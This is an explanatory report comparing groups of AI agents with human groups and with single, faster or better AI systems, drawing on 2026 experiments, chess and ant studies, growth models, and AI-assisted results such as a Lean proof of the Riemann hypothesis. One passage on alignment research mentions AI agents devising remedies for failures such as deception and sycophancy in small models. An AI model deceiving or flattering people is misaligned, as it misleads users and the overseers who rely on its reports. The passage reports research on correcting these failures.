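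That model predicts success rates from a system's general ability, its tools, the number of agents and several measures of how they coordinate. It has twenty parameters and explains 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fitting, or 41% with another measure of ability. A four-parameter version that ignores coordination explains 36%. The full model is better at ranking, and picks the best arrangement for 87% of the left-out configurations, but its forecast of a group's success rate on an unfamiliar task would be rough.

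The budgets may not have been fully matched either. Kim and colleagues gave every system the same number of tokens for reasoning, but the groups that communicated had only a third to a fifth as many successes per token as single agents. Some of the tokens used for communication seem not to have counted toward the limit. If so, the groups did worse on sequential tasks despite using more tokens, and their gains in financial analysis would shrink in a stricter comparison.

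### How many agents?

Several experiments in 2026 varied the number of agents and found that performance first rose and then fell. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing exam questions, after which one copy gave the final answer. Small models did worse with any number of extra agents. Larger ones usually improved at first and then declined, with the greatest losses in formal logic and abstract algebra, where Llama 3.1 70B lost 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. To test whether longer conversations were simply harder to read, the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler text until all were the same length, and performance still rose and then fell.

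The exact shape of these curves is doubtful, because there were only 17 questions in each subject and three runs of each. In the padded test, another model's score in abstract algebra went from 61% (31 of 51 answers correct) with two agents to 73% (37) with four and 65% (33) with eight. The decline in formal reasoning is larger and more believable. In a long argument, one agent's wrong step can spoil everything after it, and the agents could check a step only by discussing it.

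*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chores in a simulated apartment, such as fetching objects from different rooms. Each team had sixty steps in total, so a single agent could use all sixty while five agents had twelve each. Two agents did better than one for most models, but performance then levelled off and fell as the team grew to five. Larger teams held up better on chores that involved more objects, where there was more work to divide.

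Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents using two Google models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one did best with fewer. The researchers also fitted a curve to the number of turns that agents take. It predicts 7 turns for a single agent, 69 for a group of six and 157 for a group of ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large group has little left for thinking.

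Software is the clearest case in which adding agents kept helping. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code for 16 software libraries and scored them by the share of each library's tests that the code passed. A manager agent gave different files to several engineer agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raising the limit from two engineers to eight increased the average score per library from 71% to 87%, and the share of tests passed across all libraries combined from 38% to 70%. The manager didn't always use the full number, and gave the simplest libraries only two.

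These gains depended on preventing conflicts between agents. If one agent changes a function while another is writing code that uses it, each piece may work alone but fail when the two are combined. Liu and colleagues' system blocks an agent from saving its work if anyone has changed a file it relied on, and shows it the new version so it can try again. Without this, four engineer agents that worked on private copies and merged them at the end scored 64% on average, slightly below the 66% of a single agent.

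The budgets differed. The experiment cost $199 with up to two engineers and $429 with up to eight, while the single agent cost about $66, judging by the published efficiency figures. A single agent with six times the budget might have closed some of the gap. But the comparison is still relevant to the argument from groups, which is about what happens when capacity grows, and the total time stayed at about 13 hours regardless of the number of engineers.

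Every kind of group in Kim and colleagues' experiments did worse than one agent at software repairs. The contrast with writing a library probably arises because a library is easier to divide among agents. Fixing one reported bug usually takes a single chain of reasoning, but different agents can write a library's many functions at once, and tests show which of them work.

A further experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Total tokens rose with every increase in the number of agents, and the curves don't measure the quality of the applications, so eight may not be the best team size.

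### Hundreds of agents, and millions

Operators have begun to run groups much larger than these. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described a search of DNA data by agents running on its model Claude. The agents found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knew what the enzyme system does. Anthropic wrote that its scientists had given only "high-level direction". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, puts the number of agents at about 950. They worked for 21 hours, nearly 20,000 agent-hours in all.

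Credit for the discovery is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had worked on that research, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

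Searching DNA is a good candidate for a large group of agents, because they can search different stretches of the data and anyone can confirm a repeated pattern. But the group wasn't compared with a smaller one or a single agent, so we can't tell how much the number of agents contributed to the discovery. If the Copenhagen team had already found the same system, a few specialists could make the discovery, and the extra agents may mainly have made it faster.

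A much larger population of agents did badly when nobody organised it. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network for more than two million AI agents. They posted difficult exam questions, puzzles with clues spread over several messages, and simple games such as counting in turn. The agents' joint answers to the exam questions were far worse than those of a single leading model. Most of the other posts got no reply, but agents that did respond to the puzzles often combined the clues correctly. The study shows that a large number of capable agents can have very little collective capacity for a given task, but it doesn't test what two million agents could do together, because MoltBook's agents had no shared goal or reason to cooperate.

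### Comparison with human groups

Human experiments provide little evidence about divisible work, because a ten-minute task leaves little to divide. The AI experiments provide better evidence. The largest gains came from reading different documents, analysing different aspects of a company and writing different parts of a program, and the largest loss came on a task in which each step depends on the last. This is roughly the pattern one would have predicted from Steiner's classification.

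Checkable answers seem to help AI groups as they help people, although the evidence is less direct. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents that checked one another's work, or had a coordinator check it, made 23% fewer factual errors on average. The reduction was largest, at 31%, in financial analysis, where the answers are mostly numbers. In a study by He and colleagues, groups of four small agents were trained to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, where anyone can check a plan by following its steps. After the first round of training, the group submitted a valid plan on 85.7% of problems, and at least one member had found a valid plan on 86.0%. The agents therefore recognised almost every correct plan that one of them produced, as the "truth wins" scheme predicts.

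Groups of three people beat the best of three individuals at letters-to-numbers problems, but AI agents with the same information did not beat pass@n, the rate at which at least one of n independent attempts succeeds. One likely reason is that people bring different ideas, while copies of one model share many errors and so are less able to correct one another. Mixing models has not clearly solved this. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams using only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated did 2 points better.

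Another reason is that the studies measure effort differently. The letters-to-numbers experiments counted trials, so the students could discuss each trial for as long as they liked without lowering their score. He and colleagues count every word of discussion toward the effort a group of agents uses. If psychologists had given each student working alone the same total hours as a group, some of the groups' strong advantages might have disappeared.

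Adding members can hurt groups of AI agents and groups of people in similar ways. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 agents on a game borrowed from research on people. Each player privately chooses a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. Players learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If everyone reacts to "too low" by choosing a higher number, the sum overshoots, and larger groups overshoot further. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%, which is consistent with the results for human groups.

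Experience helps AI groups, as it helped the groups of people who tried to detect lies. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B agents on messages from their own group's discussions, using only messages that passed an automatic check. Over eight rounds of training, five of which produced a better version, the group's accuracy on 200 hidden-profile tasks rose from 51% to 89%. The final figure is probably too high because the researchers used the same 200 tasks to choose between versions, but each new version also beat the previous one on tasks that no earlier round had used. In a related experiment, the first round of training did not improve a single agent that had all the facts, which stayed at about 93% accuracy, but groups whose members each had only some of the facts gained 18 points, so the agents had learned to share information better without learning to reason better. Process loss may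 therefore be easier to remove in AI groups than in human ones, since operators can copy a well-trained team.

Most of these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. The experiments by He and colleagues used open models, mostly with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The strongest models Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li and Gu's team used Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are older. The newest leading models in any of the controlled tests were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *MECoBench*.

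Better models could make adding copies more useful or less. They seem to coordinate more easily. Of the four Qwen models that could pass their reading allowance to one another, only the 27B one regularly chose a single reader, and GPT-5.4 did about as well in the simulated apartment without a leader as with one. But a better model also solves more tasks alone, so a group has less to add. A team that helped a 2025 model with an hour's work might be useless to a 2026 model on the same work, but valuable on a job that takes weeks and can be divided into parts.

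## More people, more time or better thinkers

Most of the experiments so far added capacity only by adding thinkers of about the same ability. AI developers can also let a model think for longer, run it faster or train a better one. The argument from human groups assumes that these changes affect performance on a task in roughly the same way as enlarging the group does.

### Can numbers replace talent?

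*How to build a superintelligence* (2018) argues that groups of people already are superintelligences, because they can do things far beyond what any individual can. It adds that people have been able to build such groups for about 100,000 years but have seldom designed them carefully. *Are corporations superintelligent* accepts the comparison only for work that splits into pieces small enough for one person. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and the article doubts that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity.

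Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes the same distinction with aircraft and the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it would probably not have played much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion.

Whether a thousand average people could replace one outstanding mathematician depends partly on whether they can check their progress. Imagine a proof that needs five ideas, one after another. The mathematician has an 80% chance of finding each idea, and so a 33% chance of finding all five. An average person has a 1% chance of finding each. If everyone can recognise a good idea as soon as someone has it, a thousand people will complete the proof more than 99.9% of the time. If nobody can tell whether an idea is good until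 the proof is finished, one person has to find all five alone, and the chance that any of the thousand will do so is about one in ten million.

Even this is generous to the crowd, because it assumes everyone has some chance at every idea. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) points out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. If one of them were immortal and never got bored, they could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulated the mathematician John von Neumann, and still not understand linear algebra. A crowd of clerks could likewise do mathematics that none of them understood, but only by following instructions written by someone who understood far more.

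Adding more people can make up for some differences in ability but not others. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by Shockley, in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. Ten ordinary researchers might match that output if every paper counts equally. The article also mentions a Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. If all the entrants who scored zero had pooled their best answer to each problem, they would still have scored zero.

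Real organisations, though, hire specialists rather than average people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a network of specialised AI systems could likewise get around the limits of any one system, such as how much text it can take in at once. Specialisation helps when some specialist can solve each part of the problem. It's less clear that it helps with a problem like general relativity, where the hard part was finding one new way of looking at several facts together.

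### The world against the champion

Chess is useful for comparing the effects of the number of players and their ability, because large crowds have played champions and computers have since overtaken both. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and another master advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

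Yudkowsky thinks the World Team played far better than its best individual members, but that thousands of people together still couldn't beat Kasparov. On this reading, the group had a strong advantage in the psychologists' sense, but a limited one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many of the voters were too weak to contribute much. A later footnote adds that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World Team's online discussions, while the team couldn't read Kasparov's thoughts, which makes the result considerably weaker evidence.

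In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew a similar game against the world. Two games are too few to show how strong such crowds are. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent scores about 0.24 points a game on average, with a draw counting as half a point. One loss and one draw would be an ordinary result for a player that much weaker and an unsurprising one for an equal.

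Voting explains both why the crowd is good and why it stops improving. Suppose 40% of voters see the best move in a position and the rest scatter their votes over five others. The best move will win almost every time, although most voters missed it. If 20% see the best move in a harder position and 50% fall for the same tempting mistake, the crowd will make that mistake however large it is. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* describes the same effect in an AI model trained on the games of mediocre players. The model picks the move such players would most often choose, which filters out their individual blunders, so it plays better than any of them as long as their errors aren't strongly correlated.

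Discussion can stop a crowd from making some tempting mistakes. If a move loses a piece, anyone can show it by playing out the reply. A move that leads to a slightly worse position thirty moves later is much harder to refute, and avoiding such moves is what separates champions from strong amateurs.

Computers have played much better chess than the crowds did. Yudkowsky reports that the program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than Kasparov while running at 2.8 billion operations a second. A crude estimate for a human brain is 10^16 operations a second, so the program used a few million times less computation than Kasparov did. By the same estimate, the World Team had thousands of times more computation than Kasparov and lost. Even if the estimate for the brain is wrong by a large factor, the amount of thinking mattered less than how well it suited chess.

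Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, notes that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to surpassing Kasparov. Nothing during that time suggested that the best human player was near the limit of the game, and the programs kept improving afterwards.

Anyone who had used the 1999 game to judge how much better than the champion it was possible to play chess would have badly underestimated it. The same goes for Arbital's imaginary Go company, since Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. If a group outperforms its members, at least that much improvement is possible, but there may be a lot of room for a better thinker even if it doesn't. This argument suits chess and Go because their outcomes depend only on the players' moves, whereas chance limits how good a forecast can be.

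### Ants and people with the same puzzle

How much a group gains also depends on who its members are. Dreyer and colleagues (2025) had ants and people solve the same puzzle, which was to move a T-shaped load through two doorways. Giancotti's blog post *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* describes the results. Pushing the long end in first looks right but doesn't work, and the load only gets through with an indirect series of turns. The researchers scaled the rooms and the load to the solvers, so one ant, a crowd of ants, one person and a group of people all faced the same geometry.

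| Solvers | How they did |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half solved it eventually |
| About 80 ants | All solved it, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% solved it in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could not speak or gesture | About 17% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could talk | About 75% in under 13 attempts |

The ants' gain came from the way they pull. According to Dreyer and colleagues' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then follows whatever direction the load is already moving in. In a large group no single ant can turn the load, so it keeps moving, hits a wall and slides along it until it reaches an opening. A load carried by a few ants wobbles and gets stuck in dead ends. The steady motion works as a short-term memory that no individual ant has.

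Simulations are better evidence than success rates that the ants achieved something by working together. Simulated ants that follow the pulling rules and have no representation of the puzzle closely reproduce the real groups' performance. The success rates alone don't prove this, because if one ant in twenty could solve the puzzle, 80 ants working separately would include a solver 98% of the time.

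People had little use for a collective memory because each of them already had a memory and could imagine a move before making it. The silent groups wore masks and glasses and could communicate only through the force of their pulls. The others quickly followed whoever pulled first, and the groups kept trying the obvious moves, which were wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who can't debate may choose what they expect others to choose, even if they would have chosen something better alone.

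Talking removed that problem, but the groups gained only about 15 percentage points over a single person and took considerably longer. By the Lorge and Solomon formula, at least one of two people working separately would find the solution 84% of the time, while the talking groups found it 75% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues think the groups had trouble recognising their most competent member and following that person's lead.

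On the same puzzle, performance rose steeply with group size for ants and barely rose for people. This is a problem for the argument's second premise, which uses differences in group gain to show which tasks respond to capacity. A group's gain depends on both the task and the members, and is largest where the group supplies something its members lack. An AI model that loses track of long jobs might gain as the ants did from colleagues that keep a record, while its successor, with a better memory, might gain as little as the people did. However, the experiment used only one kind of puzzle, and as Giancotti notes, the people had no pen and paper or training and were not given a day to think it over.

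### What speed can do that numbers can't

Adding people to a group doesn't make any of them think faster. Arbital states the general rule that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them, because speed doesn't parallelise. Yudkowsky explains why this matters by treating time as a resource that lets events happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, because the jet built on what people had learned from the engine.

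Suppose a project needs 100 days of one person's work, and 40 of those days are steps that each depend on the one before. Ten people could share the other 60 days of work and finish the project in 46 days. A thousand people would need just over 40 days, and no team could finish in under 40. One person who thinks ten times as fast would finish in ten days.

Fast thinkers also have to wait for experiments to run. If 30 of the 100 days are spent waiting, the fast thinker needs 37 days rather than ten. Yudkowsky gives astronomy and high-energy physics as fields where this wait is the main constraint, since scientists already book every minute on the telescopes and accelerators. Doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would not give them more telescope time. Mathematics is at the opposite extreme, since it involves almost no waiting for experiments.

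Thinking probably limits progress in most sciences more than one might expect, as it does in mathematics. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories shut overnight so that their staff can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the bottleneck. If AI did the thinking much faster, equipment would become the bottleneck and people would spend more on improving it, although building new instruments takes longer than speeding up software.

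Computers could in principle run very long chains of thought. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked continuously for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the longest conversation would contain about 10^12 remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. But an operation is far simpler than a remark, and an AI model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word, so the comparison shows only how many steps a computer can perform in sequence.

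Faster thinking can mostly substitute for more people. Someone who thinks ten times as fast can do ten people's jobs one after another in the same time. The exceptions are jobs that need someone in ten places at once, and judgements that benefit from ten people's independent errors, because one fast thinker tends to make the same mistake ten times. But more people can't substitute for faster thinking when each step depends on the one before. This fits the findings that extra agents made crafting in Minecraft worse and that longer reasoning improved every pair of forecasting models that Metaculus compared. Judging from human groups is therefore most likely to underestimate AI's eventual lead on tasks with long chains of dependent steps.

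Quality is harder to compare with speed or number of people. *Superintelligence 5* notes that one can run a mind at ten times the speed or hire ten times as many people, but it isn't obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Ratings measure quality in chess, but for most work researchers can only compare one generation of models with the next and see on which tasks performance changed.

### Ten times the researchers

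Scientific research combines all these difficulties, and it's the work in which added AI capacity would matter most. Economists who model growth often assume that progress rises less than proportionally with the number of researchers, because people duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results and spend time keeping up. In a simple model, the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ, between 0 and 1, reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast.

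| Exponent | Progress with 10 times the researchers | Progress with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.25 | 1.8 times | 5.6 times |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers could run a thousand times as many copies of a model after three years. If the copies faced a penalty with an exponent of 0.5, so that research speed grew with the square root of their number, research would go about 32 times as fast. Making each researcher ten times faster avoids this penalty, apart from the waiting, because a fast researcher doesn't have to coordinate with anyone new. Some people expect even less from adding researchers. Yudkowsky describes one such position, which he doesn't hold, that returns to thinking are logarithmic, so each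 tenfold increase in researchers adds only the same fixed amount.

Yudkowsky, who says he views most fields from a distance, has the impression that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew enormously in the twentieth century, yet he sees no more relative change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

We can't infer the exponent from such a record alone. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows sixteenfold while its rate of progress stays the same. If there is no penalty for parallel work, discoveries must have become sixteen times harder to make. If the exponent is 0.5, the larger workforce provides only four times the effective research effort, so discoveries became four times harder. Both explanations fit the record, but the difference matters for AI because better organisation might reduce the penalty but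 wouldn't make discoveries easier.

Yudkowsky considers several explanations. Fields may add scientists about as fast as their problems get harder, although it's difficult to see what would keep the two rates matched across fields that nobody coordinates. Or the best discoveries may depend on earlier ones, so that extra scientists have nothing useful to do until those are made. If either is right, copies of an AI system working in parallel won't do much better than human scientists.

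Yudkowsky finds explanations that blame human institutions more plausible. Perhaps new ideas win only when the older generation retires, as the physicist Max Planck thought. Perhaps an organisation has room for only a few people to do important work, and the rest sense this and don't try, which would explain why a ten-person start-up can seem as innovative as a company of ten thousand. Or universities may know how to produce more PhDs but not more scientists. AI systems need not share these failings. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field, and he offers no measurements that would distinguish the human causes from the others.

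Both sides of the argument cite the chip-maker Intel. Yudkowsky notes that it hasn't hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because it expects its best discoveries to depend on earlier ones. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence. Its chips go into the computers that design its next, better chips, yet the result has been steady growth rather than an explosion.

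Naam's example shows that a feedback loop needn't run away, but people were part of that loop. Faster computers took over more of the simulation and drafting, while engineers made the remaining decisions at the same speed as before. As in the 100-day project, the steps that didn't speed up limited overall progress. With an AI that could do every step, the loop might behave quite differently, and we can't infer how differently from Intel's history.

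### How copies differ from colleagues

Several of the limits on human groups wouldn't apply in the same form to copies of an AI system. Every human scientist spends years learning what others already know. Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so what one copy learns in training can be given to all of them. Yudkowsky remarks that the World Team would have done much better against Kasparov if its members could have copied chess skill from one another. Shared weights should therefore raise the gains on work that a group can divide, which mainly requires enough competent workers. But they lower the gains from averaging, voting and mutual criticism, which depend on members making different mistakes.

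Copies of an AI can also communicate more easily than people can. One of Kasparov's opponents couldn't analyse a position and then pass that state of mind to a hundred others to work on its variations, because they could communicate only in words. AI copies can easily send one another long documents word for word, and developers might let them exchange their internal states directly. This should help most when no single agent can hold all the information. Easier communication doesn't help a group use the information it receives, and agents pass on mistakes as accurately as facts. In the hidden-profile tests, groups did best when the software let agents forward only the facts themselves.

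Copies have no reason to slack because a colleague is slacking, and their correct answers won't be ignored because of low rank, as a gunner's can be by his crew. They also work through the night, which Yudkowsky counts as a small multiple. These advantages bring AI groups closer to their potential on tasks where people in groups lose effort, such as Ringelmann's rope-pulling. They help less with coordination, because agents that organised themselves still spent much of their computation waiting and negotiating.

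Copying a well-trained team should also narrow the gap between a group's performance and its potential, but mainly on tasks where developers can score the group's answer. When nobody can score the answer, as with a long-term strategy, developers have little feedback for training the team together.

The most important difference may be that an AI developer doesn't have to add copies. Arbital describes a system that scales up a single mind, whereas a company can only hire more people who talk to one another. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies often plan worse than their cleverest employee would. If that is right, studies of companies and committees would predict almost no gain in strategy from added capacity, while a larger single mind could improve on the best strategist by as much as chess programs improved on Kasparov. But strategy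 also depends heavily on chance and its results take a long time to appear, so it could just as easily resemble forecasting.

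## The predicted profile against the record of 2026

The human experiments and the tests on AI agents are enough to draw up a rough capability profile for advanced AI. The table below gives that profile, adjusting the human results for the ways in which copies of a model differ from human colleagues. "Lead" means how far ahead of skilled individuals a system would be if it had far more capacity than any of them.

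| Kind of task | Example | Expected lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and divisible | Writing a software library that must pass tests | Very large | One correct attempt at each part is enough, and copies can work on all the parts at once |
| Checkable but sequential | A proof whose steps build on one another | Large, from faster and better thinkers more than from extra copies | Each step has to wait for the last, but checks stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest |
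| Information spread over many sources | Searching thousands of documents | Large while reading is the obstacle | Extra readers cover more ground, until one system can read everything |
| Estimates without a check | Guessing a rival firm's costs | Moderate | Averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones |
| Taste and open-ended judgement | Choosing which research project to fund | Small or unknown | Extra attempts are little use if nobody can recognise the best one |
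| Events governed by chance | Forecasting an election | Small on each question, large in the number of questions covered | Good forecasters may already be near the limit |

Anyone who writes such a table in December 2026 already knows most of the results. There is a clear case that the prediction came first only for the first row, which follows what Bostrom wrote about collective intelligence in 2014. A good fit in the other rows is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

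### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and volunteers confirmed it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in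 other programming languages, accepted an exported copy of the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

Laughlin's groups needed members who could recognise a correct answer. Here a program did this instead, so mathematicians could accept a proof that nobody had yet read. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

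Alpöge contributed considerably to the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account in which Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied much of the argument, including one step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The main advances came between 6 October and 16 November.

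Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have done it without such guidance. There is some evidence for this, since Claude failed when Anthropic had it attempt the hypothesis in August, though it improved a related bound. But this was not a controlled comparison, because models were improving quickly and the first advance in Alpöge's timeline is a result that OpenAI announced in October.

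If Marcus is right, the profile fits this case quite closely. Alpöge mainly contributed a sense of which approach was worth pursuing, and nobody could check that judgment until the proof was well advanced.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second result involved much less human help. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes-or-no values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each met by any one of three alternatives. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some constant c > 0, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

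In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the number of steps as roughly 2 raised to a power proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c can work. It shrinks very slowly, and with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is 0.66 for 2^100 variables and 0.13 for 2^10,000. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

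Anthropic reached the same conclusion separately. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

Fourteen million tokens is about ten million words. Someone thinking aloud at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day, would say that many in about 150 working days. Specialists had surely spent far longer on the hypothesis and its consequences over 27 years, so the amount of thinking doesn't explain the success. The model more likely succeeded because it thought better or knew more of the relevant mathematics at once. The count makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because a company that tries many open problems will publish the ones it solves, and the failed attempts use tokens too.

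People still had plenty to do afterwards. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs meant to be simple.

AI overturned a belief that many other results in the field assumed, but nobody can yet solve a real 3-SAT problem any faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever hold an input large enough for the algorithm to help.

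### How well these cases fit

Both results support the "checkable" half of the first two rows, but they are weaker evidence about divisibility. A proof is partly divisible, because different workers can prove its intermediate claims once someone has stated them. The 175,187 files of Lean look like work of that kind. Finding the plan for a proof is much more sequential. In experiments on human groups, the people added have about the same ability as the rest, so these experiments could not have shown that a better thinker would find the plan.

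Another worry is selection, since AI companies may solve whichever famous problems suit their models, and people may notice only those. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this was a fair question until November, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. That is a good but partial answer, because P versus NP is about as famous and remains open. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm comes nowhere near settling it and gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. A proof that P differs from NP would be just as checkable in Lean as Alpöge's, but being able to recognise a solution only makes the search worthwhile and doesn't ensure that anyone can find one.

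### Judgement in alignment research

Mathematics differs from most other work in many ways besides how easily results can be checked, so a fairer test would compare checkable and uncheckable work within one field. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, comes close to allowing that comparison.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents could measure whether a remedy reduced each failure. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

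*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin for each would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. The sample is also too small for the rerun to show that newer models have worse taste. But the rerun shows no sign of improvement, even though the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors.

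The two results are consistent. Suppose a laboratory has sixteen proposals, one clearly the best, and picks a winner through four knockout rounds. A judge who chooses the better of two proposals 60% of the time will pick the best one overall 13% of the time. Tossing a coin would do so 6% of the time, and a judge who is right 77% of the time would do so 35% of the time. If the laboratory can instead try every proposal and measure the results reliably, it will find the best one every time. AI agents that can measure results this way can therefore beat experts even if their own taste is poor, but they have to run all sixteen experiments.

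This comparison isn't controlled either. The two studies used different models, and the agents in the first proposed remedies for known failures, while the models in the second judged other people's plans. It is still better evidence than a comparison between theorem-proving and novel-writing, because proposing remedies and judging plans draw on much the same knowledge.

### The rows with thinner evidence

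The year's results provide less evidence on the other three rows. The forecasting bots that matched professionals on Metaculus fit the last row, although the tournaments are too small to rule out a modest lead. The 950 agents that searched DNA data fit the row on scattered information, but Anthropic did not compare them with a smaller group. The row on estimates rests mostly on arithmetic and on the résumé ratings in which different models made similar errors. A good test would have AI systems and crowds of people estimate the same unpublished quantities.

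### Results that don't fit

A test by Epoch AI in October contradicts the table's prediction of a large lead wherever a computer can score progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the researchers gave two models 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and told them to invent a way of training models that beat a strong existing method. The researchers then compared the results with a recent human invention, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

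GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% by a more generous count, but its method also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title, which amounts to no improvement.

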